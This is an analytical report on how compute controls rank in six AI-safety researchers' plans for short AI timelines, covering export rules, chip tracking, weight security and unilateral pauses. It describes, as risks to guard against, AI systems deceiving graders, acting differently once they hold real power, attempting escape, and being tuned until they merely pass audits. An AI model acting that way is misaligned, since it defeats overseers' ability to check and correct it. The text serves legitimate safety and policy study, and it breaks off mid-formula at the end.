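# Compute governance in researchers' own safety plans for short AI timelines

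## What a short-timeline safety plan is, and what controls on compute are

Compute governance is the part of AI policy that deals with computing power, or "compute". In practice, compute means the specialised chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres to train and run AI systems. The tools of compute governance include export rules, requirements to report very large training runs, and proposals for chips that report their location. Most of the literature is by policy researchers writing for governments.

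Between 2023 and 2025, a different group, technical AI safety researchers who train and test models, took up some of the same questions. Several of them thought AI able to replace top human researchers might arrive within a few years, and they posted their own plans for what to do about it. They wrote about research, security and company practice, and sometimes about governments. With only a few years and a limited number of capable people, they had to set priorities and weigh controls on chips against everything else.

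### Six plans and their authors

- Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, sorted useful actions into alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. He posted it on 6 June 2023, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.
- Buck Shlegeris (2023), in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, wrote up a conference talk on how a company might align very powerful AI if it came soon. The post went up on 7 June 2023; he worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit research group.
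- Sam Bowman (2024), in *The Checklist*, listed what Anthropic, the AI company where he led a safety research group, would need to accomplish. The date is 3 September 2024.
- Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what a company should do if it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and would accept at most three months of delay. He ran Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and posted in January 2025.
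- Josh Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, wrote a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer, also in January 2025, while at Redwood Research.
- Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* in October 2025, with a separate plan for each level of political will.

Three of the six worked at one small organisation, and the others were in close contact with it. Hobbhahn thanks Greenblatt, Clymer and Shlegeris for comments on his draft. Shlegeris says he borrowed heavily from Karnofsky. He called the hypothetical company in his talk Magma, and Clymer used the same name for his developer two years later. Where the six agree about compute, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent writers would be.

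### Short timelines

"Timelines" in this literature are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level, usually AGI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers "human-level AI" because experts use "AGI" to mean such different things. She recalls people arguing for "short timelines" before ChatGPT existed. By 2025, safety researchers used the phrase fairly specifically, to mean that AI able to replace top human researchers may arrive within about two to five years of the time of writing.

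Hobbhahn gives the most explicit timeline. In his schedule, AI systems reliably complete eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026, replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory in 2027, and by 2028 work as ten thousand to a million automated researchers inside each AI company. Those are his median dates, and he thought AI could replace a top researcher as early as the end of 2025. Clymer assumes that AI research and development "can be readily automated in 3 years at the latest". Bowman's timeline in *The Checklist* is looser. His target is AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He expects it within the decade if it is possible at all, which puts him at or slightly past the outer edge of the definition.

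The two texts of 2023 are a little different because they are nearcasts. Karnofsky had earlier coined the word for reasoning about AI strategy as if the decisive systems would arrive soon, in a world much like the present one, and Shlegeris adopted it for his talk. Writing a nearcast does not require believing that AI will come that soon.

People can plan for short timelines without thinking them likely. Hobbhahn asks only that his readers give his schedule more than about a one in ten chance. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* goes further and argues that most people should concentrate on the short case even if they are unsure of it, because fewer people are working on it, it is easier to aim at since less of the world will have changed by then, and it is probably more dangerous. These are decent reasons to prepare for short timelines. But someone who plans only for the next three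 years will discount any measure that takes five to build, however valuable it would be in a slower world, and several compute controls are slow to build.

### What makes a text an end-to-end plan

An end-to-end plan covers several kinds of work, over the whole period from now until very capable AI exists and someone has judged it safe. The definition excludes research agendas for a single technique and proposals for a single law.

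Karnofsky disliked the word "plan" because to him it suggested that failure is the default and that a number of identifiable things all have to go right. He thought the chances were better than that, so he offered a "playbook", a set of plays that would each help somewhat if they worked. His playbook still covers enough kinds of work to count as a plan in this report.

Where a plan ends matters as much as what it contains. In a comment under Bowman's checklist, Greenblatt complained that he could not judge the proposal without a clear exit and an argument that the state of the world at that point is acceptable. In several of these texts the exit is a handoff, when people entrust safety research and further AI development to AI systems. Clymer also allows a plan to end in a coordinated pause among the leading developers, lasting more than about four months, or in the developer slowing down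 alone and letting its rivals overtake it. Plans that can end in a coordinated pause need someone to verify it, and compute is the obvious thing to check. This verification isn't needed if a plan ends only in handoff.

These plans are also personal documents. Bowman says that his checklist doesn't commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Company safety frameworks are a different kind of document. The best-known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, under which the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and ties its safeguards to the results. Clymer distinguishes his playbook from such frameworks because he does not intend it to be enforceable or to let a company justify itself in public. Hobbhahn thinks the frameworks were a real step forward but are still too coarse to serve as plans. Google published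 something closer to a full company plan in April 2025. The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates it the best from any leading AI company, but says it would fail if any one of eight conditions were not met. The same essay calls a governance report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher the broadest plan in print because it works through four possible futures instead of one.

Government strategies differ again because a state can forbid the sale of a chip, while an AI company can do little more than ask for such a law or decline to buy. Most of the six authors address a company or the researchers around it, so one would expect chip restrictions to appear in their texts, if at all, as something to advocate.

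### Why compute is a handle on AI

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the standard case for governing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and outsiders can't tell who has a copy. Chips, however, are physical objects, and Sastry and his co-authors identify four properties that follow more or less directly from that.

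Large concentrations of compute are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, since a seller can withhold chips from a buyer, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Its supply chain is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. Rules for a few firms can therefore affect nearly every buyer in the world.

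A little arithmetic shows how two of these properties support each other. The compute that goes into a training run is roughly

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Several laws and proposals use a figure of 10^26 operations for a training run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, finishing the run in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw more than 20 megawatts, before cooling and networking. A load of that size is hard to hide from a grid operator. Most proposals leave small users alone because a load a thousandth as large would be easy to hide.

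According to the paper, governments could use compute in three ways: to see who is developing what, to steer resources towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules by cutting off compute to those who break them. The paper also acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time, and that careless controls could invade privacy or concentrate power in whoever runs them. The first problem worries planners with short timelines most, because they expect AI systems to speed up algorithmic progress. If that happens on a fixed stock of chips, the number of chips becomes a worse guide to what the AI running on them can do.

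### The instruments

Compute controls are rules or mechanisms that limit who may hold or use AI compute, set conditions for doing so, or monitor those who do. They differ a good deal in whose consent they need.

Export controls limit where chips may go. The United States set the main precedent in October 2022, when it began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. One government can do this alone, without the buyer's agreement, as long as the suppliers fall under its law or that of its allies. But an export rule applies at the border, and by itself it does not show what people do with chips that have already crossed it, or with chips they rent in a third country.

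A training-compute threshold imposes duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must then assess and reduce that risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds mostly determine which developers must report to the government and take precautions. They don't take away anyone's chips, and governments largely rely on developers to report their own compute totals.

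Chip location tracking is meant to detect smuggling. In one design, a chip exchanges signed messages with a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. An enforcement agency could then notice that chips sold to a data centre in one country were in another.

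On-chip mechanisms put the rule into the chip's hardware or built-in software. A chip might slow down unless someone renews its licence, block connections to more than a set number of other chips, or keep a signed record of its work that an inspector can compare with what the owner declared. Features in the silicon must be designed in before manufacture, so they don't affect chips already installed. They must also withstand owners who have physical access to the chip and want to defeat them.

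Under verified caps, states agree to limit the compute that anyone may hold or use in a single run, and each checks that the others comply. Evidence could come from inspections, chip registers, satellite images and on-chip records. This is the most demanding instrument, because rivals have to agree to it and trust the evidence. It is also the only one on the list that could hold back every leading developer at once, including the one whose safety team is writing the plan. Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario, "Off Switch and Halt", is of this kind. In it, governments first build the capacity to stop dangerous AI development, then use it.

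### What competes with compute controls for priority

Alignment research tries to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend, and to find ways of telling whether the attempt has worked. The second aim may be harder. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog want to reach a point where they can be confident that alignment has succeeded when it appears to have, but they doubt that the field will reach that point in time.

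Monitoring and containment guard against the possibility that alignment has failed. People and automated checkers watch what an AI system does, and the developer limits what it can reach, so that a system with bad aims would struggle to do serious damage. Laboratory practice covers a company's own decisions about which tests a model must pass before release, who has the authority to stop a launch, and what to tell the public. It includes frameworks such as responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

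Weight security is the protection of a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, from theft. A thief can use the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a five-level scale for weight security that the safety plans often use.

| Level | Attackers the defences should be likely to stop |
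|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers, with modest effort |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last step is disputed. Hobbhahn asks for at least SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher, and doubts that any company could implement all of SL5 within two or three years. Greenblatt, commenting on *The Checklist*, wants SL5 or better as soon as AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. He also warns against confusing SL5 with ASL-5. Bowman uses Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which grade the risk a model poses and the safeguards it calls for.

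Weight security and compute controls both aim to keep dangerous capabilities out of other hands, and one can partly substitute for the other. A thief with stolen weights still needs chips to run them at scale. But an export ban on chips is much less useful if a rival can steal the finished model.

### Four roles for compute in a plan

The word "compute" appears throughout these texts in four distinct roles, only one of which involves a compute control. Most mentions are not about governance.

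In these plans, compute is often a resource that the careful developer has to obtain. Bowman worries that Anthropic's safety work would lose most of its influence if the company could not get enough compute to stay near the frontier, and Clymer lists more investment and compute among the benefits of advancing quickly. Authors who think this way have some reason to be wary of general limits on chips, which would bind the careful developer too.

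A developer can also set aside compute for safety research. The same chips can train a stronger model or run experiments on the safety of the current one, and Clymer expects the developer in his plan to "spend all their chips" on safety at some stage, including its literal chips. This changes how the developer divides its own compute without changing anyone else's use.

A third approach is to treat compute as an asset to guard. Clymer wants his developer to negotiate with hardware companies for chips that run only approved code and for trusted execution environments, which are areas of a chip that isolate data and code from the rest of the machine. He also wants safeguards against tampering in the hardware supply chain. Hobbhahn adds that no employee should be able to run a large training job on the company's machines unnoticed. These measures protect the developer's model from thieves, the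 developer's staff and the model's own attempts to escape.

Finally, a plan can restrict other people's compute, and only measures that do this count as compute controls. The six texts give them little space. In a single passage, Shlegeris supposes that the world wanted to stop anyone from training models above a certain size without first passing safety tests. He asks how it would technically ensure that nobody had enough compute to do so, and suggests that AI systems might help to find out. Clymer has one line about adopting and improving measures for verifying agreements. Greenblatt is more enthusiastic in his comment on Bowman. He would put vast amounts of AI labour into making coordination easier, for example through better satellite tracking of data centres.

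The same chip feature can be a security measure or a compute control. A sealed area on a chip that hides a model's weights from thieves could, with some redesign, also produce the signed records that a treaty inspector needs. Clymer asks for this feature as a security measure. It would be a compute control if a government required it in every exported chip to check what foreign owners were doing. Whether an on-chip feature counts as a compute control therefore depends on whom it constrains, and a plan that appears to be about hardware governance may include such features only for security.

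### How to infer a rank

A plan's priorities are easiest to identify when its author states an order. Hobbhahn puts his measures into two layers and calls the upper one absolutely required. Clymer labels his priorities P0, P1 and P2. Sometimes an author gives shares of effort, which indicate priorities in much the same way. Clymer, for example, says that early on his developer should lose no more than about 5 per cent of its speed to safety work.

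The plans rank measures by different criteria, so their order alone can mislead a reader. Hobbhahn sorts measures into layers by whether a plan can do without them. Clymer scores them by how much safety they add for the resources they take, how useful they are to other developers, and how much they gain from an early start, though he says he holds these scores weakly. A very important measure could still score low on his list if little useful work can be done in advance. Greenblatt calls extreme security the most important intervention "on current margins", meaning that the next person or dollar does the most good there. A researcher could therefore consistently rank chip controls low on one criterion and high on another.

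Other authors rank measures conditionally, with priorities that depend on circumstances. Clymer's P0 to P2 hold only until AI makes the work of improving AI software about three times as fast. He also calls a long coordinated pause the most preferred outcome, "if it can be achieved". Greenblatt builds his whole text around such conditions. Conditional rankings are the most informative kind of evidence on compute controls because they separate how much good a measure would do from how likely it is to happen. An author may rank a compute treaty near the bottom because he thinks it would do little good, or because he thinks it would do a great deal of good but will not happen. New evidence that governments are willing to act should change the second author's ranking but not the first's.

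The remaining case is silence, where a plan does not mention compute controls or mentions them once in passing. Silence will sometimes mean that the author ranks these controls low, but the plans also give other reasons for what they leave out. Hobbhahn says that a great plan would have a third, fourth and fifth layer, which he omits on purpose, and he lists good international governance among the things he hopes for but does not discuss. Bowman warns that his role and background tilt his checklist towards technical research. Clymer's plan is for a company and, as he says, does not directly apply to governments. Shlegeris plans for a dire situation and regards keeping the world out of it as someone else's job. Silence alone therefore doesn't show whether an author thinks a measure is useless, too slow, or already being handled by others.

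Leaving a topic out of a plan is usable evidence only if the author also states an assumption that explains the omission. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post made this point, observing that the plan assumes governments will not react in time and so leaves out most of the work that might make the American government more likely to get involved, or to do something useful if it did. The commenter thought the assumption reasonable and suggested a second plan that relied mainly on government action. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write it.

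## Plans for a careful AI developer: Karnofsky's playbook and Bowman's checklist

Karnofsky and Bowman both place much of their hope in a careful AI developer that stays close to the front of the field, takes more precautions than its rivals, and uses its first human-level systems to help make later ones safe. Such a plan is vulnerable to what everyone else does in the meantime. Compute controls are one possible response, but neither author treats them as a separate part of his plan.

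### Karnofsky's four categories

Karnofsky sees two problems. First, someone has to build roughly human-level AI that is safe to use. Then the people who have it must keep others around the world from deploying dangerous versions, which he calls the deployment problem. He hopes that careful developers will band together, with help from safe AI systems, until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. For each of his four kinds of work, he asks what modest progress would achieve, and what a big success would achieve if the other three were going badly.

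Modest progress in alignment research could matter because the first human-level systems might be fairly easy to align. Karnofsky thinks a lot depends on whether AI systems can score well in training by deceiving their graders. If they rarely can, they may simply learn to do what their supervisors intend. One convincing demonstration of a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave would also strengthen the case for regulation. The biggest success would be a technique that keeps working far beyond human ability and places little burden on the developer, but he thinks this is unlikely to arrive soon.

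He thinks a handful of very good information security people could make it difficult and unreliable even for a state to steal a finished model. Even if a theft only takes many months longer, that helps, because in his view careful developers need those months. He also doubts that a thief would get the full benefit from the weights alone, since the thief would have to rebuild much of the software and working practices around the model.

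The careful company is the most controversial item. Such a company could earn money for alignment work, develop practices that other companies copy, and give safety-minded people experience and credibility. With a lead of several months, it could use its first human-level systems to do an enormous amount of safety research before anyone caught up. Karnofsky calls this the trickiest of his interventions, with the largest downside, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will. He also discloses that his wife co-founded Anthropic, is its president, and holds a significant stake in it and in OpenAI, and he says this may affect his views. This conflict of interest is relevant here because a general limit on compute would also bind those two companies.

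Some critics say that anyone who joins an AI company becomes part of the problem. Karnofsky grants that a world where many people do this looks worse than one where almost nobody does, but he thinks the second world can't be achieved. Most of the people pushing AI forward, he says, don't believe in existential risk or don't care about it, so they wouldn't change course if the people who do care held back. By 2025 he was saying that the race is not a coordination problem.

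That claim affects which compute controls are likely to work. In a coordination problem, every developer would prefer that all of them slow down, but each keeps going because it can't trust the others. Verified caps on compute suit this situation well because they supply the missing trust. If most developers want to race anyway, few will agree to caps, and verification won't change that because mistrust isn't why they race. That leaves controls imposed on unwilling developers, such as export rules or domestic law. A reader who accepts Karnofsky's diagnosis should therefore expect less from voluntary agreements, but has no reason to expect less from controls that governments can apply without consent.

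The fourth category is standards and monitoring. Karnofsky doesn't rank the four. He says most people can reasonably choose among them by personal fit, though he thinks standards and security get too little attention from people worried about existential risk. Compute controls are not on the list, and he mentions compute only in a footnote.

### What enforcement abroad would need

One would expect to find controls on chips under standards and monitoring. Karnofsky describes how this category might develop from a weak start, a voluntary standard built around a dangerous capability. His example is an AI that could survive and spread by itself, running thousands of copies with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal, so that a few private companies could not shut it down. Under the standard, a company whose model seems able to do this must not deploy it or scale up significantly until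 it gives strong assurances of security and alignment.

In Karnofsky's scenario, several leading companies sign on to a standard. Companies that hold out start to look odd and have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Campaigns on farm animal welfare have moved one company after another in much the same way. At this stage the standard is easy to game, and a company that abandons it only has to say so. But auditors and test designers build up expertise around it, and when a government decides to regulate, it hires them and copies their framework. In the last step the United States, perhaps with other governments, enforces the standard internationally by threatening sanctions, cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures". Karnofsky thinks people are wrong to dismiss international standards because treaties are hard to reach. The United States has imposed its wishes on other countries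 before without treaties or permission.

The early steps need no control on chips, because a company that has agreed to an audit can let the auditor check its records to see whether it has scaled up.

The last step is different because the government has to find a foreign developer that would rather stay hidden. It could use spies or intercepted messages, and it could test any model the developer released. If the developer releases nothing, its data centre is probably the easiest thing to find, for the same reasons that compute is detectable in general. Of the possible sanctions, denying a country chips would slow an AI project most directly, and the United States had been doing this to China for about eight months when Karnofsky posted his playbook. Cyberwarfare would presumably target the data centre or the developer's network.

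Karnofsky's biggest success story requires some way to monitor compute abroad and would probably use chip denial as a weapon. It could work without verified caps or chips that enforce rules by themselves. He names none of these instruments, so a reader could reasonably miss that one of the playbook's four parts depends on some of them.

The footnote that does mention compute tells us how much time such enforcement could buy. It quotes a comment by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, which Karnofsky calls reasonable. Shulman starts from the growth of effective compute, a measure that usually combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a rule holds a defector to 1/*k* of the leaders' resources, then the defector reaches today's frontier after

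delay = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Shulman assumes growth of fourfold a year or more and a defector with a sixteenth of the resources. At exactly fourfold growth the delay is two years, and at tenfold it would be about fourteen months. He gives a range of one to two years, or less once progress has accelerated. Tightening the rule adds surprisingly little delay, since at fourfold growth a government that wanted three years instead of two would have to hold the defector to a sixty-fourth of the resources.

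Shulman contrasts this with older technologies. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut their adoption by more than half, and the countries that kept using them did not end up growing all the world's food or taking over every industry that uses a lot of electricity. But a country that breaks a rule on AI could reach dangerous capabilities within a year or two. He still thinks the delay is worthwhile, because an extra three, six or twelve months might be enough to get alignment to work, or to learn to read what an AI system is thinking.

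His argument applies to an export ban as much as to a licensing rule. It suggests that compute controls gain a limited amount of time, which is most useful to a planner who already has something to do with it. For someone who expects human-level AI in three years, a two-year delay is very large. But the formula assumes that the rule is already in force and that the defector's share stays fixed, and both take effort to achieve.

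### Chips in Karnofsky's other writing

The playbook draws on a series of earlier pieces, one of which mentions chips. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. One use he lists for Magma's powerful systems, if they were safe, is helping companies and governments coordinate, for example by designing ways for them to monitor each other that would expose risky behaviour while protecting privacy and trade secrets. He does not specify there what they would monitor.

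In a companion nearcast on the deployment problem, Karnofsky adds an invented body, the International AI Agency, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would track advanced AI projects, press them to take precautions, and act to shut down dangerous ones. In the footnotes, he suggests that important AI chips could have features that let other parties monitor their use or even switch them off in some circumstances. Rivals could then agree to give each other access to these features, somewhat in the spirit of the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states allow one another's unarmed observation flights. He calls the idea of promoting such chips speculative. He also imagines large compute providers giving preference to organisations that the agency endorses.

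Karnofsky had therefore thought about on-chip controls before he wrote the playbook, and left them out. The most likely explanation is in his *How major governments can help with the most important century*, posted in February 2023, a few months before the playbook. It doesn't mention chips or compute. He says he is nervous about most ways governments could get involved in AI at that point, because little is known about what the important future situations will look like, and because governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also worries that governments think mostly about building powerful AI before other countries do, and too little about dangers that everyone shares.

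He therefore advises governments to avoid premature action and build expertise. His main concrete suggestion is that they invest in intelligence on the state of AI in other countries, so they know if a rival is close to deploying something dangerous and don't race out of paranoia if it isn't. Counting a rival's chips would be a natural part of that work, though he doesn't mention it.

Further down, among a few other low-risk ideas, he advises governments to "keep options open for future monitoring and regulation" and links to an example in the newsletter Slow Boring, probably Matthew Yglesias's September 2022 column *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*. Yglesias had noticed that companies whose own founders thought AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons did not isolate their systems from the internet, as the law requires for nuclear weapons computers. He blamed competition,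 because a company that accepted inconvenient precautions would make a less responsible one more likely to win. American regulation could fix this at home, but then Chinese companies might win instead. Yglesias proposed regulating through ASML's monopoly, which by one account he cites had taken $9 billion and 17 years to develop.

If that is the column he meant, Karnofsky's example of an option to keep open was a compute control. He would then have given it so little space because he feared that governments would commit to the wrong thing too early. That fear is sensible, but some options are harder to keep open than others. A government can put off an export rule and still adopt it later, but chips that report their own use have to exist in large numbers by the time anyone wants the reports. A government that waits on those chips has in practice given up that option for some years.

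### Shlegeris's plan and his second thoughts

In Shlegeris's talk, Magma believes that if it does not use its transformative AI, someone less careful will cause a catastrophe. The company therefore has to weigh the risk of doing nothing against the risk that its own systems turn on it. Shlegeris considers only a one- or two-year period in which AI goes from not very important to overwhelming.

Karnofsky first describes how a company would train such a system if it only wanted to make money. It would train the system cheaply on internet text, then reward it for good performance on useful tasks. Two things can go wrong even when the results look good. People may grade the system inaccurately because it knows things about the effects of its actions that they don't, and training then rewards it for manipulating them. Or the system may behave perfectly during testing and differently once it has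 real power. This second failure is called the King Lear problem, after the king who hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him.

Karnofsky calls his remedies fairly obvious. Developers can use other AI systems to help with the grading, repeatedly stage fake opportunities for a takeover to see whether the system acts on them, and train it to report suspicious behaviour by other copies of itself. None of these is guaranteed to work. In principle, recognising a staged situation is easier than building a perfect one, so Magma is relying on its AI systems not yet being good enough to tell the difference.

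These precautions use up Magma's slack, Shlegeris's term for the efficiency it can give up without losing to its rivals. Magma can use weaker models than it could build, keep them away from tasks where a mistake would be catastrophic, or pay people to do work that AI could do more cheaply. Compute controls would matter here because slowing Magma's rivals gives it more slack. Shlegeris takes the amount of slack as given and asks how best to use it.

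By the time he posted the talk, he regretted its tone. He now put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years under a plan like his, and he called the plan "objectively unacceptable". He explains that this risk had come to sound low to him because his own estimates had once been much higher and he spent much of his time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies, talked him out of that view. He came to think that the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances, after society had failed massively to coordinate.

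Shlegeris suggested aiming for something nearer 1 per cent and gave two main ways to get there. One is to have much better arguments that a system is safe than the rough tests in his talk could provide. The other is to "go slower at the end", so that companies automate research and development over a decade instead of passing through explosive growth in a single year. A company can work on better arguments by itself, but it can't take ten years to do what its rivals do in one unless something also slows them down. Shlegeris doesn't say in the preface what that would be. The closest he comes is a brief suggestion in the talk that AI might help prevent anyone from having enough compute for an untested model. Given his own estimate of the danger, going slower, which involves other people's compute, looks at least as important as the technical work he was describing.

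### Bowman's three chapters

*The Checklist* came fifteen months later, from inside an AI company. Bowman assumes that transformative AI will arrive this decade, "in a business and policy and cultural context that's not wildly different from ...". He also assumes that such AI could speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within months or a few years. He describes all his assumptions as plausible enough to plan around, but not certain.

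The policy assumption partly explains why the list contains no controls on other people's compute. A company that expects governments to behave much as they do now has little reason to plan for a treaty. But American chip export controls and a duty to report very large training runs were already in place in September 2024, and Bowman could have discussed either without assuming any change in policy.

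He divides the work into three chapters according to what Anthropic's best models can do.

| Chapter | Anthropic's best models | The work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | Nineteen goals, from alignment techniques to security and evaluations |
| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | Transformative, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | Six goals, including the full alignment of superhuman systems |
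| 3. Life after TAI | Broadly superhuman | No goals |

Bowman's first chapter opens with the goal "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". Under it, he names a shortage of compute as a threat to Anthropic's safety work, along with a bungled training run or a missed change in methods. He calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in this chapter, subject to safety constraints that he says could be very demanding. He doesn't argue against general limits on compute.

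Most of the remaining goals are technical. Early transformative systems should be aligned well enough to do a lot of useful research without serious failures, and Anthropic should surround them with safeguards that would hold even if the systems were trying to do harm. The company should prepare safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. It hopes to support these cases with interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model.

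Some of Bowman's goals reach beyond the company. He wants Anthropic's scaling policy to pass what he calls the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about the dangers of advanced AI. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone in charge of it who thinks safety concerns about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. Bowman doubts that any policy can pass without outside judges. He says the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic can't address directly is the lack of respected third-party organisations able to rule on whether a system is safe. He wants people to trust these organisations so widely that avoiding them would look suspicious.

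His plan for less careful developers is mostly to prepare for the harm they might cause. He thinks the AI ecosystem as a whole is very unlikely to keep the risks of early transformative AI under control indefinitely, so he wants Anthropic to help governments harden critical infrastructure and other targets. A government could also try to stop some of those developers from getting chips, which would allow more time for this hardening.

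The goal of protecting algorithmic secrets also bears on compute, though Bowman doesn't spell out how. He thinks secrets may be much harder to protect than weights, because a departing employee can remember an important finding and explain it in a few sentences. If he is right, rivals will eventually learn how to build what Anthropic builds, and access to chips will account for more of any remaining gap between them.

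In the second chapter, Anthropic must defend its weights against attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority, probably with measures such as air gaps that make research much harder. Before the chapter ends, it must also have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or done something nearly as difficult to rule out a catastrophic loss of control. AI systems at about human level would do much of this work. Bowman lists no goals for the third chapter because he expects the important decisions to have been made by then, with governments heavily involved. If Anthropic is still making large decisions, he wants it to help hand them over to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

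So in his account the policy context changes only once the systems already exist. He doesn't discuss what governments might usefully do about compute before then.

### A pause by one company

One measure in the first chapter would slow AI development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it then stood, Anthropic was to stop deploying or scaling up its models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Bowman wanted the company to prepare for a pause of unknown length. It might have to cancel large deployments, and in the worst case the cost could threaten its survival. Good preparation could determine whether the company recovered from the damage to its finances and morale.

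A pause of this kind restricts only one company's use of its own chips. It removes the danger from that company's next model, and it might persuade others to pause or alarm a government into acting, but rivals can keep training. If they are three months behind and the pause lasts six months, they will be about three months ahead when it ends. By Bowman's reasoning, Anthropic will then have lost much of the influence that justified staying near the frontier. The commitments to pause and to stay near the frontier are compatible as long as no pause has to last longer than the company's lead.

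Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

The change removes the pledge in a close race, where keeping it would have hurt the company most. A cynical reader will see a company abandoning a promise as it became harder to keep, while a more sympathetic one will say that a pause does little for safety if it simply hands the lead to someone less careful. Either way, a plan for a careful developer can no longer count on that developer to stop by itself when others are close behind. Verified limits on compute are the main candidate for stopping all developers together, which would address the sympathetic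 reader's objection. We can't tell from this episode whether anyone could get such limits agreed, but it makes their absence from a plan like Bowman's a more serious gap than it looked in 2024.

### How the alignment problem gets solved, and how long it takes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the three chapters to the business plan of *South Park*'s Underpants Gnomes, who steal underpants and expect a profit but have only a question mark for the step in between. He saw the same gap in Bowman's plan at the stage where AI does the homework. Mowshowitz agreed that a company that carried out the list would be in a vastly better position than one that did not, but he thought most of it amounted to advice to do the safety work properly. He found no explanation of how to do that work or why finishing the list would be enough. Hobbhahn also later judged lists like these insufficient.

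The objection is a fair criticism of the checklist as Bowman wrote it. But one reader replied that people were already publishing early examples of AI systems doing alignment research, so the middle step had more substance than the joke implied. Those examples were small and are weak evidence about superhuman systems.

Greenblatt made a similar complaint in his comment. He noted that Bowman asks for a perfect solution to alignment without listing concrete research bets that might produce one, and he thought few such bets existed. He proposed a less ambitious goal instead, in which developers build AI systems that can replace top human experts and that people can trust at least as much as they would trust a well-regarded human, even on questions where nobody can check the answer. Developers would then pause. He wanted perhaps five years or more between the first fully transformative systems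 and anything wildly superhuman, because he thought much of the risk came from building wildly superhuman systems.

He feared that "perfectly solve alignment", followed by a handover to the government, would lead people to build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as they could, so he would put far more effort into buying time. Some of that effort would go into making governments and companies more willing to make sacrifices for coordination, for example by demonstrating dangerous capabilities to them. He also wanted to use AI labour to develop rewards for those who join, penalties for those who refuse, and ways to monitor data centres. He included this monitoring, which amounts to a compute control, because he thought alignment research alone wouldn't be ready.

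Bowman described the middle step more fully in 2025 in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model by ordinary methods and then audits it in many ways at once, using interpretability tools and behavioural tests. If an audit turns up signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds training to before the problem arose, changes something and tries again. Once a model passes every audit, the developer deploys it and keeps monitoring it. Bowman thinks that half a dozen independent checks, each built to a high standard, should catch any dangerous misalignment in a system that is not yet much more capable than people.

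Repeated attempts bring a danger of their own, which Bowman acknowledges. Someone who keeps changing a model until it passes may end up with one that is good at passing. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the starting odds matter. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability *p*, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned model slips through every check with probability *e*. The chance that a model which has passed is in fact misaligned is then

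(1 − *p*)*e* / ((1 − *p*)*e* + *p*).

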